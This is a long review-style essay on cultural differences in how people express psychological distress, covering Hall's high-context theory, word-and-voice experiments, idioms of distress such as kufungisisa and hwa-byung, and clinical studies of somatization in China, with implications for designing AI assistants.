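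There are also reasons to doubt the similarity between Japan and the United States. People probably judge their own indirectness against the people around them, so a student who is blunt by Tokyo standards may not be blunt by Californian ones. The researchers dropped about half of the communication statements because these did not form scales that worked across all four countries, which may have excluded some local ways of being indirect. They also thought their students were atypical, since the Japanese sample was scarcely more group-minded than the American one.

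Thomas Holtgraves's conversational indirectness scale, published in 1997, separates two habits that Hall treated as one: speaking indirectly and looking for indirect meanings in what others say. Koreans scored higher on the scale than Americans. The distinction is useful because an assistant has to pick up on the hints of users who speak indirectly, and users who look for indirect meanings may read unintended coldness into its brief replies.

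The best recent support for Hall comes from *Empirical measurement of Hall's communication styles theory* (Friedmann, Vescovi and Weiss-Sidi, 2023). Friedmann and colleagues criticized earlier scales for relying mostly on students, skipping translation or framing questions from a Western perspective. In four studies with 1,285 people, their scale predicted whether someone belonged to the Chinese, Israeli or American group, in line with Hall's continuum. The scale covers social relations and reasoning from context. They built it to help marketers segment their customers, and people with higher scores preferred a product when its commercial stressed social benefits.

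This is evidence that the three groups differ on average, but it is weaker evidence about how they express distress. Groups could differ in how much they rely on friends and relatives without differing in how they hint that they are unhappy. Finding three nationalities in the expected order also does not validate a list of thirty.

Reardon and Miller (2012), in *The effect of response scale type on cross‐cultural construct measures*, raised the problem that all of these questionnaires use language to measure how people use language. Someone who avoids blunt statements in conversation may also avoid answering "strongly agree". Reardon and Miller tested three answer formats in 23 countries and found that all three worked adequately, so the problem may be less serious than it sounds. But the questionnaires still rely on people's own reports of their habits, which may be inaccurate.

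### Words against tone of voice

Shinobu Kitayama and Keiko Ishii studied the contrast without asking participants to describe themselves. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and slow down when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. In their version, participants hear emotional words one at a time. A later Japanese experiment used *arigatai* (grateful) and *atatakai* (warm) as pleasant words, and *tsurai* (bitter) and *zurui* (sly) as unpleasant ones. Speakers said each word in both a smooth, round voice and a harsh, constricted one.

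Participants judge whether the meaning of a word is pleasant and try to ignore the voice. If they take longer to judge "grateful" in a harsh voice than in a smooth one, the voice still affected their judgment. The interference score is the average response time when word and voice don't match minus the average when they do. Participants can also judge the voice and ignore the word, which gives a second interference score.

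In *Word and voice*, Kitayama and Ishii (2002) tested native speakers of Japanese and English, using words and voices of comparable emotional strength in the two languages. The voice interfered more with judging the word in Japanese than in English, while the reverse was true of the word's interference with judging the voice. Both results fit Hall's claim that Japanese listeners attend more to what surrounds the words.

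However, the Japanese participants heard Japanese and the English speakers heard English, so the results could not separate the effects of language and culture. Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama addressed this in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone* (2003). They first confirmed that Americans had more trouble ignoring a word's meaning, while Japanese people had more trouble ignoring the tone of voice. They then tested Tagalog-English bilinguals in the Philippines, who had more trouble ignoring the tone of voice in both languages.

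So listening to English doesn't by itself produce the American pattern. This agrees with the refusal studies, in which Japanese people answering in English kept much of their Japanese pattern. The results from the bilinguals don't rule out an effect of language, because they could have learned the habit through Tagalog and carried it over to English.

The effect is small in absolute terms. *Interdependence Modulates the Brain Response to Word-Voice Incongruity* (Ishii, Kobayashi and Kitayama, 2010) reports results from 43 Japanese adults who did the word-judging task. A mismatched voice slowed the men by an average of 54 milliseconds and the women by 71. Participants pressed the wrong button on only 2.5% of trials. The task therefore measures where attention goes in the first second, and people who attend to the voice still understand the words.

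The interference also varies with the situation. The researchers showed half of the participants two simple drawn faces on the instruction screen before each word. The men's interference nearly doubled, to 103 milliseconds, while the women's stayed about the same at 62. Brain recordings showed a stronger response to mismatches when the faces were present, and a stronger response in women than in men. The women's reaction times did not follow that pattern, so the gender difference is less certain. Ishii (2011) compared Japanese and American participants and found that the voice interfered more for the Japanese, but that faces increased the interference in both groups.

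The difference between groups appears in childhood. In *Take your word or tone for it*, Yang, Wang and Wang (2021) turned the task into computer games for 121 European American and 120 Chinese children aged four to nine. The Chinese children paid more spontaneous attention to tone.

Other tasks give less consistent results. In *The Interplay Between Emotional Semantics and Prosody* (Carbone, Filippi and Petrone, 2025), 77 French listeners rated how pleasant and how intense sentences sounded. Some sentences had emotional words and a neutral voice ("She found love"), and others had neutral words and an emotional voice ("He went into town"). The voice conveyed emotion better than the words did. The French rank fairly high on the Halls' scale, so this result alone does not contradict Hall's theory. But Ben-David and colleagues (2016) found that English speakers also give more weight to tone,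 and Mandarin speakers have given more weight to words when they had to choose among seven emotions.

These findings are compatible if the tasks measure different things. People rating a sentence can use both its words and its tone, whereas participants in Kitayama and Ishii's task try to ignore one of the two while answering quickly. Tone is also harder to judge when there are more emotions to choose from. The findings support a narrower claim than Hall's. In quick judgements of good or bad, Japanese, Filipino and Chinese participants have attended to tone more than North Americans have. This does not show that Americans ignore tone, or that people in every culture classed as high-context listen as the Japanese do.

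### Relationships, settings and the typed chat

How much people leave unsaid depends on more than nationality. Hall's best example compares twins with lawyers, and twins from Ohio can leave more unsaid than two strangers in Osaka. Religion may matter too. Ishii, Kobayashi and Kitayama cite work by Sanchez-Burks in which Americans from Catholic backgrounds were more sensitive to tone than those from Protestant ones. A person's state of mind may also matter, since in other experiments people paid more attention to tone after they recalled a rejection or the researchers made them sad. *A Comparison of Mexican and US American Students’ Perceptions* raises the possibility that shared training could outweigh nationality in offices, in contrast to Hall's account of Mexico as a high-context culture.

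Hall and Hall add that changing the level of context also communicates something. An American boss who normally uses first names can show annoyance by switching to a formal address. In a Japanese office, people start the day with honorifics and drop them as things go well. These observations are more useful to an assistant than the country list because they compare a person's behavior with their own earlier behavior. If a user has been chatty all week and now writes "Please revise the attached," something has probably changed, although the user may only be in a hurry.

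Typed chat removes the voice, face, pauses and physical setting, which are among the places where, by Hall's definition, a high-context message carries most of its information. Typing should therefore lose more of what high-context speakers mean. They may compensate by being more explicit. Bernstein argued that people choose their words more fully when they can't take the listener's understanding for granted, and users share very little background with a machine. Or they may write as they would speak to a friend, in which case "It's been a bit busy lately" arrives without the sigh that would have explained it. We can't tell which from the word-and-voice experiments, because typed messages have no voice. Those experiments are more relevant to spoken assistants. A product that converts speech to text before the model receives it discards the tone, and may lose the most information from users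 who rely heavily on tone.

Some differences remain in writing. In *Cultural Differences in the Perception of Daily Stress*, Japanese and European Canadian students wrote about stressful experiences, and a program counted the words. Physical words made up 4.66% of the Japanese accounts and 2.68% of the Canadian ones. Words for emotional states, such as "worry", made up 5.63% and 6.48% respectively, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The physical category includes words for perception ("heard") as well as bodily states ("tiresome"), so it doesn't measure physical symptoms alone. By the same calculation as before, a random Japanese student would use a larger share of physical words than a random Canadian about 69% of the time. An assistant that looked only for emotion words would therefore find somewhat less evidence of distress in the Japanese accounts.

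### What a designer could rely on

Designers can rely on the part of Hall's idea that concerns messages, which is that some depend heavily on context the reader can't see. An assistant can notice when it lacks that context. If a user writes "You can imagine how my mother took it," the assistant usually doesn't know enough to tell, so asking is better than guessing. Remembering earlier conversations, if the user has agreed to that, supplies some of the missing context. The Halls also observed that people feel talked down to when they get information they don't need, and someone who has just hinted at bad news may feel this way about a reply with five paragraphs on coping with stress.

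The word-and-voice experiments are a good reason to keep the user's tone of voice as an input to spoken assistants, and to test whether an assistant uses it equally well for different groups. They don't justify interpreting a Japanese user's typed words differently from an American's.

The stereotype begins with the country list. Suppose a developer tells a model that Korean users are indirect and that it should look for hidden distress in what they write. Gudykunst and colleagues' averages, taken at face value, imply that a random Korean student is more indirect than a random American one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Based on that small difference, the instruction would lower the threshold for inferring distress in every Korean user, and those who meant exactly what they wrote would have to keep assuring the assistant that they were all right.

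## Ethnography and indigenous psychologies of distress

A woman in Harare who tells an assistant that she has been "thinking too much" may be mildly worried or close to suicide. Knowing who says this, what they say it about, and how the people around her usually respond would help the assistant interpret her sentence, whereas even an accurate score for how indirect Zimbabweans are would not. Anthropologists gather this kind of knowledge by spending long periods in a community, and many of those who study suffering use the concept of the idiom of distress, which Mark Nichter introduced in 1981.

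Nichter developed the concept of idioms of distress while studying Havik Brahmin women in South India, who had weak social support and few chances to express their feelings outside the household. In *Culture-bound syndromes, idioms of distress, and cultural concepts of distress*, Kaiser and Weaver recall that a wife might show her distress after a quarrel by serving lukewarm tea to her husband's guests. Her husband presumably understood what she meant, but a guest from elsewhere might not have.

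In *Idioms of Distress Revisited* (2010), Nichter describes idioms of distress as ways of experiencing and expressing distress that carry meaning in a particular place. They range from mild stress to suffering that leaves people unable to function, and many aren't verbal. People may ask for medicines, refuse them, or start smoking alone instead of with friends. Doctors in South India spoke of a "Gulf syndrome" among workers who came home after long contracts in the Arabian Gulf and had many diagnostic tests run on themselves or their wives. Nichter interprets the tests as expressions of vulnerability that also gave relatives an occasion to show concern. If one of these workers pasted the blood results into a chat, an AI assistant might explain the cholesterol levels and miss the distress.

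Nichter also distinguishes an idiom from a cultural syndrome, which is an ailment that a community recognises and names. People do not always use such an ailment as a signal. Some Indian women mention vaginal discharge to convey stress, but others worry about it in silence because their community associates it with infidelity.

### How fieldwork establishes an idiom

Nichter thought earlier researchers had spent too much effort describing unusual conditions and too little asking why a person chose one way of showing distress over the others available. To answer that, a fieldworker has to learn what the alternatives are, what problems each would cause for the sufferer and the household, and how relatives and healers respond. Their response can change the complaint, so if nobody reacts to a daughter-in-law's headaches, she may stop mentioning them and begin refusing food.

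Researchers often look for local words for distress by describing a person and asking what is wrong with them. Selim (2010), in *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, did this in two villages where an earlier survey had asked about *bishonnota*, the literal translation of "depression". Hardly anyone recognised the word. The villagers said the person described had *chinta rog*, or "worry illness". They talked about bodily symptoms, and mentioned sadness when Selim asked further.

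A weakness of this method is that researchers usually write the story to fit a psychiatric diagnosis, so the answer is a local name for an imported category. Watching what people do is a useful check. In Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, Keys, Kaiser, Kohrt and colleagues combined 11 focus groups and 31 interviews with 142 observations of patients and clinicians, and identified 17 idioms. According to *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain*, more than half of the idioms that came up in consultations concerned the head or the heart. The health workers treated these as physical complaints and did not discuss what the patients had lost. They missed the idioms even though they met the patients in person, whereas an AI assistant usually has only the person's words to go on.

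### Five idioms and what a literal reader would make of them

*Kufungisisa* is the Shona word for thinking too much. A speaker may use it to name a complaint or to explain others, such as poor sleep. Shona listeners understand that some trouble, perhaps a failing marriage or unpaid school fees, has taken over the person's thoughts. The word can describe an ordinary bad week, but Patel and colleagues found in 1995 that people who reported kufungisisa scored higher for depression and anxiety. Someone who took the phrase literally might mistake it for indecision and offer advice on making decisions faster.

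*Nervios*, or nerves, is common among Spanish speakers in Latin America and the United States. *The social meanings of nervios* describes 28 Salvadorans with the condition and concludes that Latinos use the word for physical symptoms, emotional states, and changes in their families and society. English readers may take it to mean ordinary nervousness, such as before an exam. The acute form, *ataque de nervios*, can include screaming, trembling and throwing things. Guarnaccia and colleagues found in 1993 that people who had experienced an *ataque* had about eight times the odds of having attempted suicide. But when Lewis-Fernández and colleagues asked Puerto Ricans about their first *ataque*, 71% said they had felt better afterwards. Someone's use of the term is a good reason to ask about their safety, but it doesn't show that they are in danger now.

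Koreans with *hwa-byung*, or "fire illness", describe heat rising in the body, a tight chest or a lump in the upper abdomen. Korean listeners understand that the person has suppressed anger for years, often at a husband or in-laws. The psychiatrist Sung Kil Min has described it as an anger syndrome, and it can occur with major depression. Someone who takes these complaints literally would suspect heartburn, the menopause or heart disease. People with *hwa-byung* can have heart disease too, so an assistant should keep medical causes in mind and also ask what has been happening at home.

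"Tension" is easy to overlook as a term for distress because it is an English word, and an American reader would probably think of a stressful day or a stiff neck. In Indian English, "Don't take tension" is an everyday way to say "Don't worry". But among women in urban North India, "tension" can also mean a condition of sudden anger, irritation, circling thoughts and sleeplessness, often after conflict at home. Women who reported more of these symptoms scored higher for depression and anxiety. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* documents the word in urban Bangladesh as well. Psychiatric care carries heavy stigma in North India, so someone who would never say "depressed" may be willing to say "tension".

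Cambodians fear *khyâl* attacks, or wind attacks. In Cambodian accounts of the body, *khyâl* is a wind that flows along the limbs with the blood. During an attack, which lasts minutes or hours, people believe the flow has stopped and wind and blood are surging upward. They may fear losing the use of their arms and legs. Nichter calls these attacks a good indicator of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among Cambodian refugees. "Wind" in English suggests indigestion, and a reader who recognized a panic attack would still not know what harm the person feared.

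Fieldwork can also show how local terms rank in severity. *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries* describes a progression of distress that women in rural Mali recognise around pregnancy and birth. *Gèlèya* (difficulties) can lead to *tôôrô* (pain), then to *hamin* (worry) and finally to *dusukasi* (a crying heart). An English reader working from the translations would probably rank pain as more severe than worry, but in this progression worry is more severe.

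### Two reviews of the fieldwork

Two reviews, each covering 138 publications, have brought together much of this research. In *How is depression experienced around the world?*, Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues (2017) reviewed qualitative studies of depression covering 170 study populations and 77 nationalities or ethnic groups. They counted how often each feature of depression came up and compared the results with the criteria for major depression in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual.

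Only seven of the 15 most frequently mentioned features of depression were among the DSM's diagnostic criteria. *Explanatory models of depression in sub-Saharan Africa* (Mayston, Frissa and colleagues, 2020) summarises the others as including social isolation, crying, anger and pain. *Adolescent perspectives on depression as a disease of loneliness* reports that in non-Western populations, sadness came up 68% of the time and isolation or loneliness 52%. People seldom mentioned poor concentration, which is one of the DSM's criteria.

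These figures show what people mention when they talk about depression, not everything they experience. Someone may have trouble concentrating and never think to say so. But an assistant also depends on what people mention. If a developer used the manual's criteria to define distress for an assistant, it would look for concentration problems that users rarely mention and could miss the loneliness they often mention. Sadness was the most common answer in non-Western populations too, so the figures don't separate them sharply from Western ones.

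*Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed publications from 1979 to 2014 on the idiom in its title. Sixty came from Africa, 41 from Southeast Asia and only four from the United States or Europe. This imbalance is partly because the review excluded "over thinking" and similar expressions, which many English speakers would use.

People used the idiom "thinking too much" in different ways. In 48 publications it was mainly a symptom of something broader, in 38 a condition in its own right, and in 27 the cause of another problem. The most common reasons for it were relationship trouble and lack of money. In 14 publications people believed it could lead to death, including by suicide, and in 19 they believed it could lead to madness or another severe disorder. Some people saw it as milder, and when told about a character who was thinking too much, they said the character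 had problems but was not ill.

In Nicaragua, Yarris interviewed grandmothers raising the children of daughters who had emigrated. The grandmothers were grateful for the money their daughters sent, but they worried about them and felt abandoned. They called this *pensando mucho* and said it gave them "brainache." Kaiser and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat the idiom as another name for a psychiatric disorder, and this example supports that view. If an AI assistant responded to such a grandmother with information about depression, she could reasonably feel that it had missed what she said about her daughter.

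How strongly "thinking a lot" indicates distress depends on who says it. Among Cambodian refugees, Hinton and colleagues found that it was one of the best ways to tell three levels of PTSD severity apart. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* reports brief episodes in which people thought over a problem, dealt with it and came to no harm. People can also keep using the idiom when they change languages. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* cites a British comparison in which Pakistani patients were more likely than White patients to mention "too much thinking". It also cites an Australian study in which people of Sri Lankan heritage explained their depression as overthinking, while Anglo-Australians did not. The same English words from two users can therefore give an assistant quite different amounts of evidence.

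The review also describes how people cope with these thoughts. Many said being alone made the thinking worse and preferred activity and company. Others recommended quiet time, and in two studies people thought talking about their problems could bring misfortune on others. Suppressing the thoughts was the most common strategy, although one woman compared that advice to being told "don't be ill, stop being ill". An assistant can't tell from the idiom alone which suggestion will help, but it can ask the person what usually does.

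### The listener's part

Each of these idioms includes at least a phrase or gesture that a listener can recognise. Scholars in several Asian countries have also described a listener's duty to notice what somebody has barely expressed. Much of this work belongs to indigenous psychology, which starts from a people's own concepts instead of imported ones.

Virgilio Enriquez founded the Filipino version, *Sikolohiyang Pilipino*, in the 1970s, objecting that researchers had been describing Filipinos in American categories. Its central concept is *kapwa*, a self shared with others. *Pakikiramdam* is the skill of sensing another person's state before acting, and Enriquez thought the other social values depended on it. Rita Mataragnon examined *pakikiramdam* in the 1980s as a mixture of subtlety and sensitivity.

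Melba Maggay's *Pahiwatig* (2002) covers the speaker's side of indirect communication. *Pahiwatig* means hinting, and it includes silence, jokes, go-betweens and remarks meant to be overheard. A familiar Filipino example is *tampo*, in which a hurt person goes quiet and says that nothing is wrong. Someone close is expected to notice and coax them out of it, and anyone who takes the denial at face value is *manhid* (numb). But people show *tampo* to those they are close to, so a user may not expect an assistant to respond to it.

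The Korean equivalent of *pakikiramdam* is *nunchi*, literally "eye-measure", which Sang-Chin Choi and Soo-Hyang Choi have linked to situations where speaking outright would be awkward. Koreans praise people who have quick *nunchi*. They also speak of "watching *nunchi*", as a junior employee does around a moody boss, so the duty to understand can fall most heavily on those with less power.

In Satoshi Ishii's 1984 model of Japanese communication, the speaker holds back out of *enryo* (restraint) and expresses only a small part of the thought, and the listener fills in the rest by *sasshi* (guessing). Takeo Doi's *The Anatomy of Dependence* describes a listener who didn't guess. Soon after Doi arrived in the United States, an American he was visiting asked whether he was hungry and mentioned that there was ice cream. Doi was hungry but could not admit it to a stranger, so he said no and waited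 for the host to ask again. The host said "I see." Doi had been hoping for a little *amae* (depending on another person's indulgence). An AI assistant that offers support once and accepts the first no does what Doi's host did.

Ge Gao and Stella Ting-Toomey's *Communicating Effectively with the Chinese* (1998) describes *hanxu*, a contained and implicit way of communicating that leaves part of the meaning for the listener to fill in. It applies to strong positive and negative feelings, so an assistant could underrate a user's joy as easily as their grief.

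If these accounts are right, asking "Are you all right?" can be a small failure, because it makes the person say what they hoped to leave unsaid. An offer that the user can accept without admitting anything would fit better. The bereaved employee who wrote "don't worry about me" might accept an assistant's offer to draft the messages to relatives as well. Nobody has tested whether users from these countries prefer such offers.

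The evidence for all these concepts is mostly vocabulary, examples and the scholars' own experience. It shows what people admire in a listener, not how well they listen. In a survey by Gudykunst and colleagues, Japanese students rated themselves below Americans at inferring what others mean, so having a word for the skill does not necessarily mean that a country has more of it.

### From an idiom to a questionnaire

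The Shona Symptom Questionnaire, used in Zimbabwean clinics, draws on local idioms of distress. *Prevalence and Correlates of Common Mental Disorders among Mothers of Young Children* describes how the questionnaire's developers interviewed 110 patients with evident mental disorders and collected 47 local idioms. They combined these with items from a World Health Organization questionnaire to produce 14 yes-or-no questions about the past week. Seven of the questions, including those on sadness and poor sleep, match items on the international list. The other seven are local and include thinking too much.

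The developers then compared people's scores with a standard psychiatric interview and with the judgement of care providers. At a cut-off of 8 or more, the questionnaire detected 67% of people with a disorder (its sensitivity) and correctly identified 83% of those without one (its specificity). *Validation of the posttraumatic stress disorder checklist* reports a later validation in a Zimbabwean population with high rates of HIV, where a cut-off of 9 gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 73%.

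The share of flagged people who really have a disorder also depends on how common disorders are:

share = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the proportion of people with a disorder. The table applies both sets of figures to an imaginary clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a disorder.

| Validation | Disorders detected | Disorders missed | False alarms | Flagged patients with a disorder |
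|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cut-off 8 | 134 | 66 | 136 | 50% |
| Later, cut-off 9 | 168 | 32 | 216 | 44% |

With the later figures, the questionnaire would miss about half as many people and raise 80 more false alarms. The higher cut-off can't explain this, because raising a cut-off makes a questionnaire miss more people. The patients or the diagnoses used for comparison must have differed. Even with a careful local questionnaire, about half of the people flagged in such a clinic would have no disorder. That is acceptable if a conversation follows, but less so if an assistant responds to every flag with a crisis line number.

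It is hard to say how much the local items add. *Effect of a brief psychological intervention for common mental disorders* reports that, among people with HIV, the Shona questionnaire detected 88% of disorders and correctly ruled out a disorder in 76% of those without one. The figures for a Shona translation of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, were 85% and 69%. The two questionnaires have different targets, so the gap doesn't show much about the value of local items. There is better evidence that local idioms help predict how people cope with daily life. In Sri Lanka, Jayawickreme and colleagues found in 2012 that idioms improved predictions of impairment beyond those from a PTSD scale and a depression inventory.

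Idioms of distress do not always transfer between cultures. *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)* (Haroz, Bass and colleagues, 2017) describes a 29-item questionnaire built from features of depression that recur across regions. Among 147 clinic patients in Myanmar, it predicted impairment beyond what the PHQ-9 did. But when the researchers asked 60 participants to explain selected questions, 15 had trouble with "feeling weakness in your heart", and people thought the heart items were about medical problems. Only one person suggested that stomach pain could come from stress, while others mentioned spicy food. A developer who taught a model that Asian users express sadness through the heart would be wrong about these patients.

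Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench used the Shona questionnaire from the start. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* describes the pilot, in which patients sat with a lay health worker on a wooden bench in the clinic garden and worked through their problems one at a time. The questionnaire was the main measure of whether this helped. Patients filled it in six to eight weeks after their first session while the lay worker was away, which made it easier to answer honestly. In a randomised trial that Chibanda and colleagues published in 2016, patients who used the bench averaged 3.8 on the questionnaire after six months, compared with 8.9 for those who received enhanced usual care.

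Researchers have since used the questionnaire in Tanzania, Zambia and Kenya. According to *Impact of the DREAMS interventions on Common mental disorders among adolescent girls*, the Kenyan team dropped the question about stomach ache because it "does not explicitly measure mental well-being". That takes the question literally, but the original team had kept it because it helped to identify distressed patients. The right threshold for young people is also unsettled. *Common mental health and emotional and behavioural disorders among adolescents* mentions proposals of 5 and 8.

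### Do these concepts freeze cultures, or recur everywhere?

The 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual listed "culture-bound syndromes" in an appendix. Nichter and other anthropologists objected that this presented the syndromes as timeless, almost as "museum exotica", in Kaiser and Weaver's phrase. The 2013 edition replaced the term with "cultural concepts of distress", which allows for change. Kirmayer and Young raised a related concern about idioms of distress, which are often fragmentary, tentative and contradictory in real use. Nichter agrees, but replies that the concept was always about how people negotiate meaning with one another.

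Idioms of distress keep changing. *Highly Sensitive Person* describes visitors to a Tokyo café who use that English label to talk about discomfort without the stigma of a diagnosis. Among Quechua speakers in Peru, *traumadu*, borrowed from the Spanish for "traumatised", now refers to learning difficulties and antisocial behaviour in young people. People also use psychiatric terms such as "depression" and "ADHD" as idioms, so a user who says "I'm so depressed" may not be reporting an illness. A glossary that a model learned from older ethnographies would not include these uses.

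Other critics say that supposedly unique conditions occur everywhere under different names. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Concepts of Distress* makes this point about the syndromes. Similar doubts apply to the listener's virtues. The Korean writer O-Young Lee pointed out that Korean has equivalents of *amae*, which Doi treated as a distinctively Japanese word. Niiya, Ellsworth and Yamaguchi reported in 2006 that Americans, too, felt pleased when a friend made an unreasonable request of them.

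Much of this criticism is correct, and Kaiser and Weaver accept part of it. They want researchers to study idioms in rich countries too, and cite work on "ulcer" as one. Lower back pain in the United States may be another, since it is linked to overwork and to having more than one can bear. But similar idioms can still differ in ways that matter to a listener, as the Cambodian refugees and the Khwe show. The more serious problem is that the concept may be too broad. If tea, smoking, blood tests and online gaming can all be idioms of distress, researchers need a way to tell when they aren't, and Kaiser and Weaver admit that the field lacks clear boundaries. An AI assistant that applied the concept too broadly would read distress into ordinary remarks about tea.

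Abramowitz's fieldwork in Liberia describes how humanitarian organisations learned about Open Mole, a local condition through which people spoke of suffering and loss, and treated it as PTSD, depression or anxiety. According to Nichter, Liberians quickly learned to tell stories that fitted the diagnosis and justified long-term medication. Users could similarly learn which phrases get a sympathetic reply from an assistant and leave out the rest.

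## Clinical comparisons of how patients report depression

In a 1993 survey of 19,223 people in seven regions of China, only 16 said they had ever had a mood disorder. According to Ryder, Yang and Heine in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress*, such figures would make depression several hundred times rarer in China than in North America. The usual explanation is that depressed Chinese people tell doctors about their headaches and poor sleep but not their sadness. Psychiatrists call this somatic presentation, or somatization.

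This led to a broader claim that Eastern patients report bodily symptoms and Western patients report emotional ones, and researchers have built a test of language models on it. An AI assistant that looks for sad words will miss depression in many Eastern users if the claim is right, while one that suspects depression behind every Chinese user's headache will raise many false alarms if it is wrong.

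### Neurasthenia in Hunan

The claim comes mainly from Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist who went to Hunan Medical College in 1980. Doctors there often diagnosed neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", which covers exhaustion, poor sleep, headaches and trouble concentrating. An American physician had coined the term in 1869, but American psychiatrists had just dropped it.

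Kleinman's *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982) reports interviews with 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia. By the criteria of the American diagnostic manual, 87 of them had major depression. Yet only 9% gave depressed mood as a chief complaint, while 90% complained of headaches, 78% of insomnia and 73% of dizziness.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Neurasthenia is diagnosed largely from bodily complaints, so patients with that diagnosis were bound to have them, and Kleinman had no Western group for comparison. Not all the complaints were indirect expressions of sadness, since 44 of the patients had undiagnosed chronic pain. The researchers judged that antidepressants helped most of the depressed patients, but far fewer patients felt that their problems at work or at home had eased.

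The patients had also just lived through the Cultural Revolution. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia* recounts how Kleinman and his wife Joan later interpreted the dizziness as a bodily expression of a society that had broken down, and as silent criticism where open criticism was dangerous. Two of his Chinese collaborators, Derson Young and Shuiyuan Xiao, rejected this approach as unscientific. Other Chinese psychiatrists took his study to mean that they had been misdiagnosing depression. Partly because of his study, leading hospitals began to diagnose depression more often, and "depression" is now an everyday word in China.

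### Two groups of outpatients

*Do the Chinese somatize depression?* (Parker, Cheah and Roy, 2001) compared 50 Malaysian Chinese and 50 white Australian outpatients with major depression. When asked which symptom had done most to bring them to the psychiatrist, 60% of the Malaysian Chinese and 13% of the Australians named a bodily symptom.

The patients then went through a list of 39 symptoms, and most of the difference in bodily symptoms disappeared. In each group, 64% reported aches and pains, and insomnia was almost equally common (84% of Malaysians and 86% of Australians). The large differences were in thoughts and feelings. Only 36% of the Malaysians said they felt helpless or hopeless, compared with 94% of the Australians, and 70% reported depressed mood, compared with 98%. So the Malaysians mentioned bodily symptoms first, but most of them acknowledged low mood when asked.

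The two groups differed in how they were recruited and surveyed, as well as in ancestry. One psychiatrist recruited all the Australians and another recruited all the Malaysians, and the psychiatrist who recruited the Malaysians sat with them while they filled in the form. The translations may also have contained errors. Suicidal thoughts were more common among the Malaysians than the Australians (84% against 54%), but thoughts of death were less common (40% against 76%), which is hard to explain.

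The Malaysians' average total on the symptom list was 38.9, well below the Australians' 54.2, although the psychiatrists had rated the Malaysians as more severely depressed. Different psychiatrists made those ratings, so they may not be comparable. But a system that scored distress by how many symptoms patients acknowledged, and how often they had them, would have rated the Australians as more distressed on average.

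### The same patients, asked in three ways

Somatization can mean at least three things, which Ryder and colleagues distinguish by how patients respond as the doctor keeps asking questions. One patient may experience depression mainly in the body, so careful questions reveal little sadness. A second may feel both sadness and bodily symptoms but consider the bodily symptoms more important, so the sadness comes out but stays in the background. A third may feel both but conceal the sadness, and will emphasize bodily complaints less after thorough questioning. An assistant's questions could help reveal sadness in the second and third patients but would reveal little in the first.

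In 2008 Ryder, Yang, Heine and others published the study that came closest to telling these apart. In 2002 they had recruited 175 Chinese outpatients in Changsha, at the hospital where Kleinman had worked, and 107 Canadian outpatients of European descent in Toronto. To avoid imposing one country's diagnosis, they accepted anyone with at least one core symptom of depression or neurasthenia under American, international or Chinese criteria.

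Each patient reported symptoms in three ways. First, an interviewer asked an open question about why they had come and noted the first four problems they mentioned. The interviewer then went through a fixed list of symptoms, rating each from 0 to 3. Patients also filled in a questionnaire by themselves.

| Method | Bodily symptoms | Psychological symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Chinese patients reported more, but the gap shrank markedly after adjustment for demographics | Canadians reported more |
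| Structured interview | Chinese patients reported more | Canadians reported more |
| Private questionnaire | No difference | Canadians reported more |

The gap in reported bodily symptoms did not appear on the questionnaire, as it should have if Chinese patients simply felt depression in their bodies. It was clearest in the structured interview, where an unfamiliar clinician asked the questions, so it did not shrink steadily as the questions became more thorough. The presence of a stranger seems to have mattered more than the thoroughness of the questions. Typing to an assistant is more like filling in the questionnaire, although users may not trust that what they type will stay private.

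In *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the same patients' answers one symptom at a time and found a different pattern. They used differential item functioning, which identifies symptoms that depart from a group's general pattern, and also counted individual complaints.

| Symptom | How it came up | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Patient volunteered it | 56.0% | 48.6% |
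| Hopelessness | Patient volunteered it | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Fatigue | Patient volunteered it | 21.1% | 28.0% |
| Pain | Patient volunteered it | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Weight gain | Structured interview | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| Sleeping too much | Structured interview | 5.7% | 17.8% |

More than half of the Chinese patients mentioned depressed mood without prompting, a slightly higher proportion than among the Canadians, though the difference could be chance. Twenty-two years earlier, at the same hospital, only 9% of Kleinman's patients had given depressed mood as a chief complaint. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kleinman studied only neurasthenia patients, but such a large change probably reflects a real shift in what people were willing to say.

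The Canadians had some bodily symptoms that the Chinese patients rarely reported, such as weight gain and oversleeping. Questionnaires often leave these out of the bodily score because they are the opposites of the usual weight loss and insomnia. The claim that Western patients don't somatize may therefore depend partly on which symptoms researchers chose to count.

These patients had all reached psychiatric clinics, but by different routes. Most in Changsha had referred themselves to a "neurosis" clinic in a general hospital. In Toronto, family doctors had usually sent patients to a specialist depression clinic, so many had already heard a doctor call their problem depression. That could partly explain their readiness to talk about it in psychological terms.

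### Depressed patients at ordinary clinics

Most depressed people who see a doctor go to a general clinic first. A World Health Organization study, which Simon and colleagues reported in 1999, screened 25,916 patients at 15 such clinics in 14 countries and found 1,146 with major depression. Of these, 69% had given only bodily symptoms as their reason for coming. The proportion ranged from 45% in Paris to 95% at the Turkish centre. Reporting only bodily symptoms, which is said to be typical of Easterners, was therefore common in Paris too.

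When interviewers asked directly about psychological symptoms, only 11% of the depressed patients denied having any. About half had several unexplained bodily symptoms. Neither proportion differed significantly between centres, but the patients' opening complaints varied.

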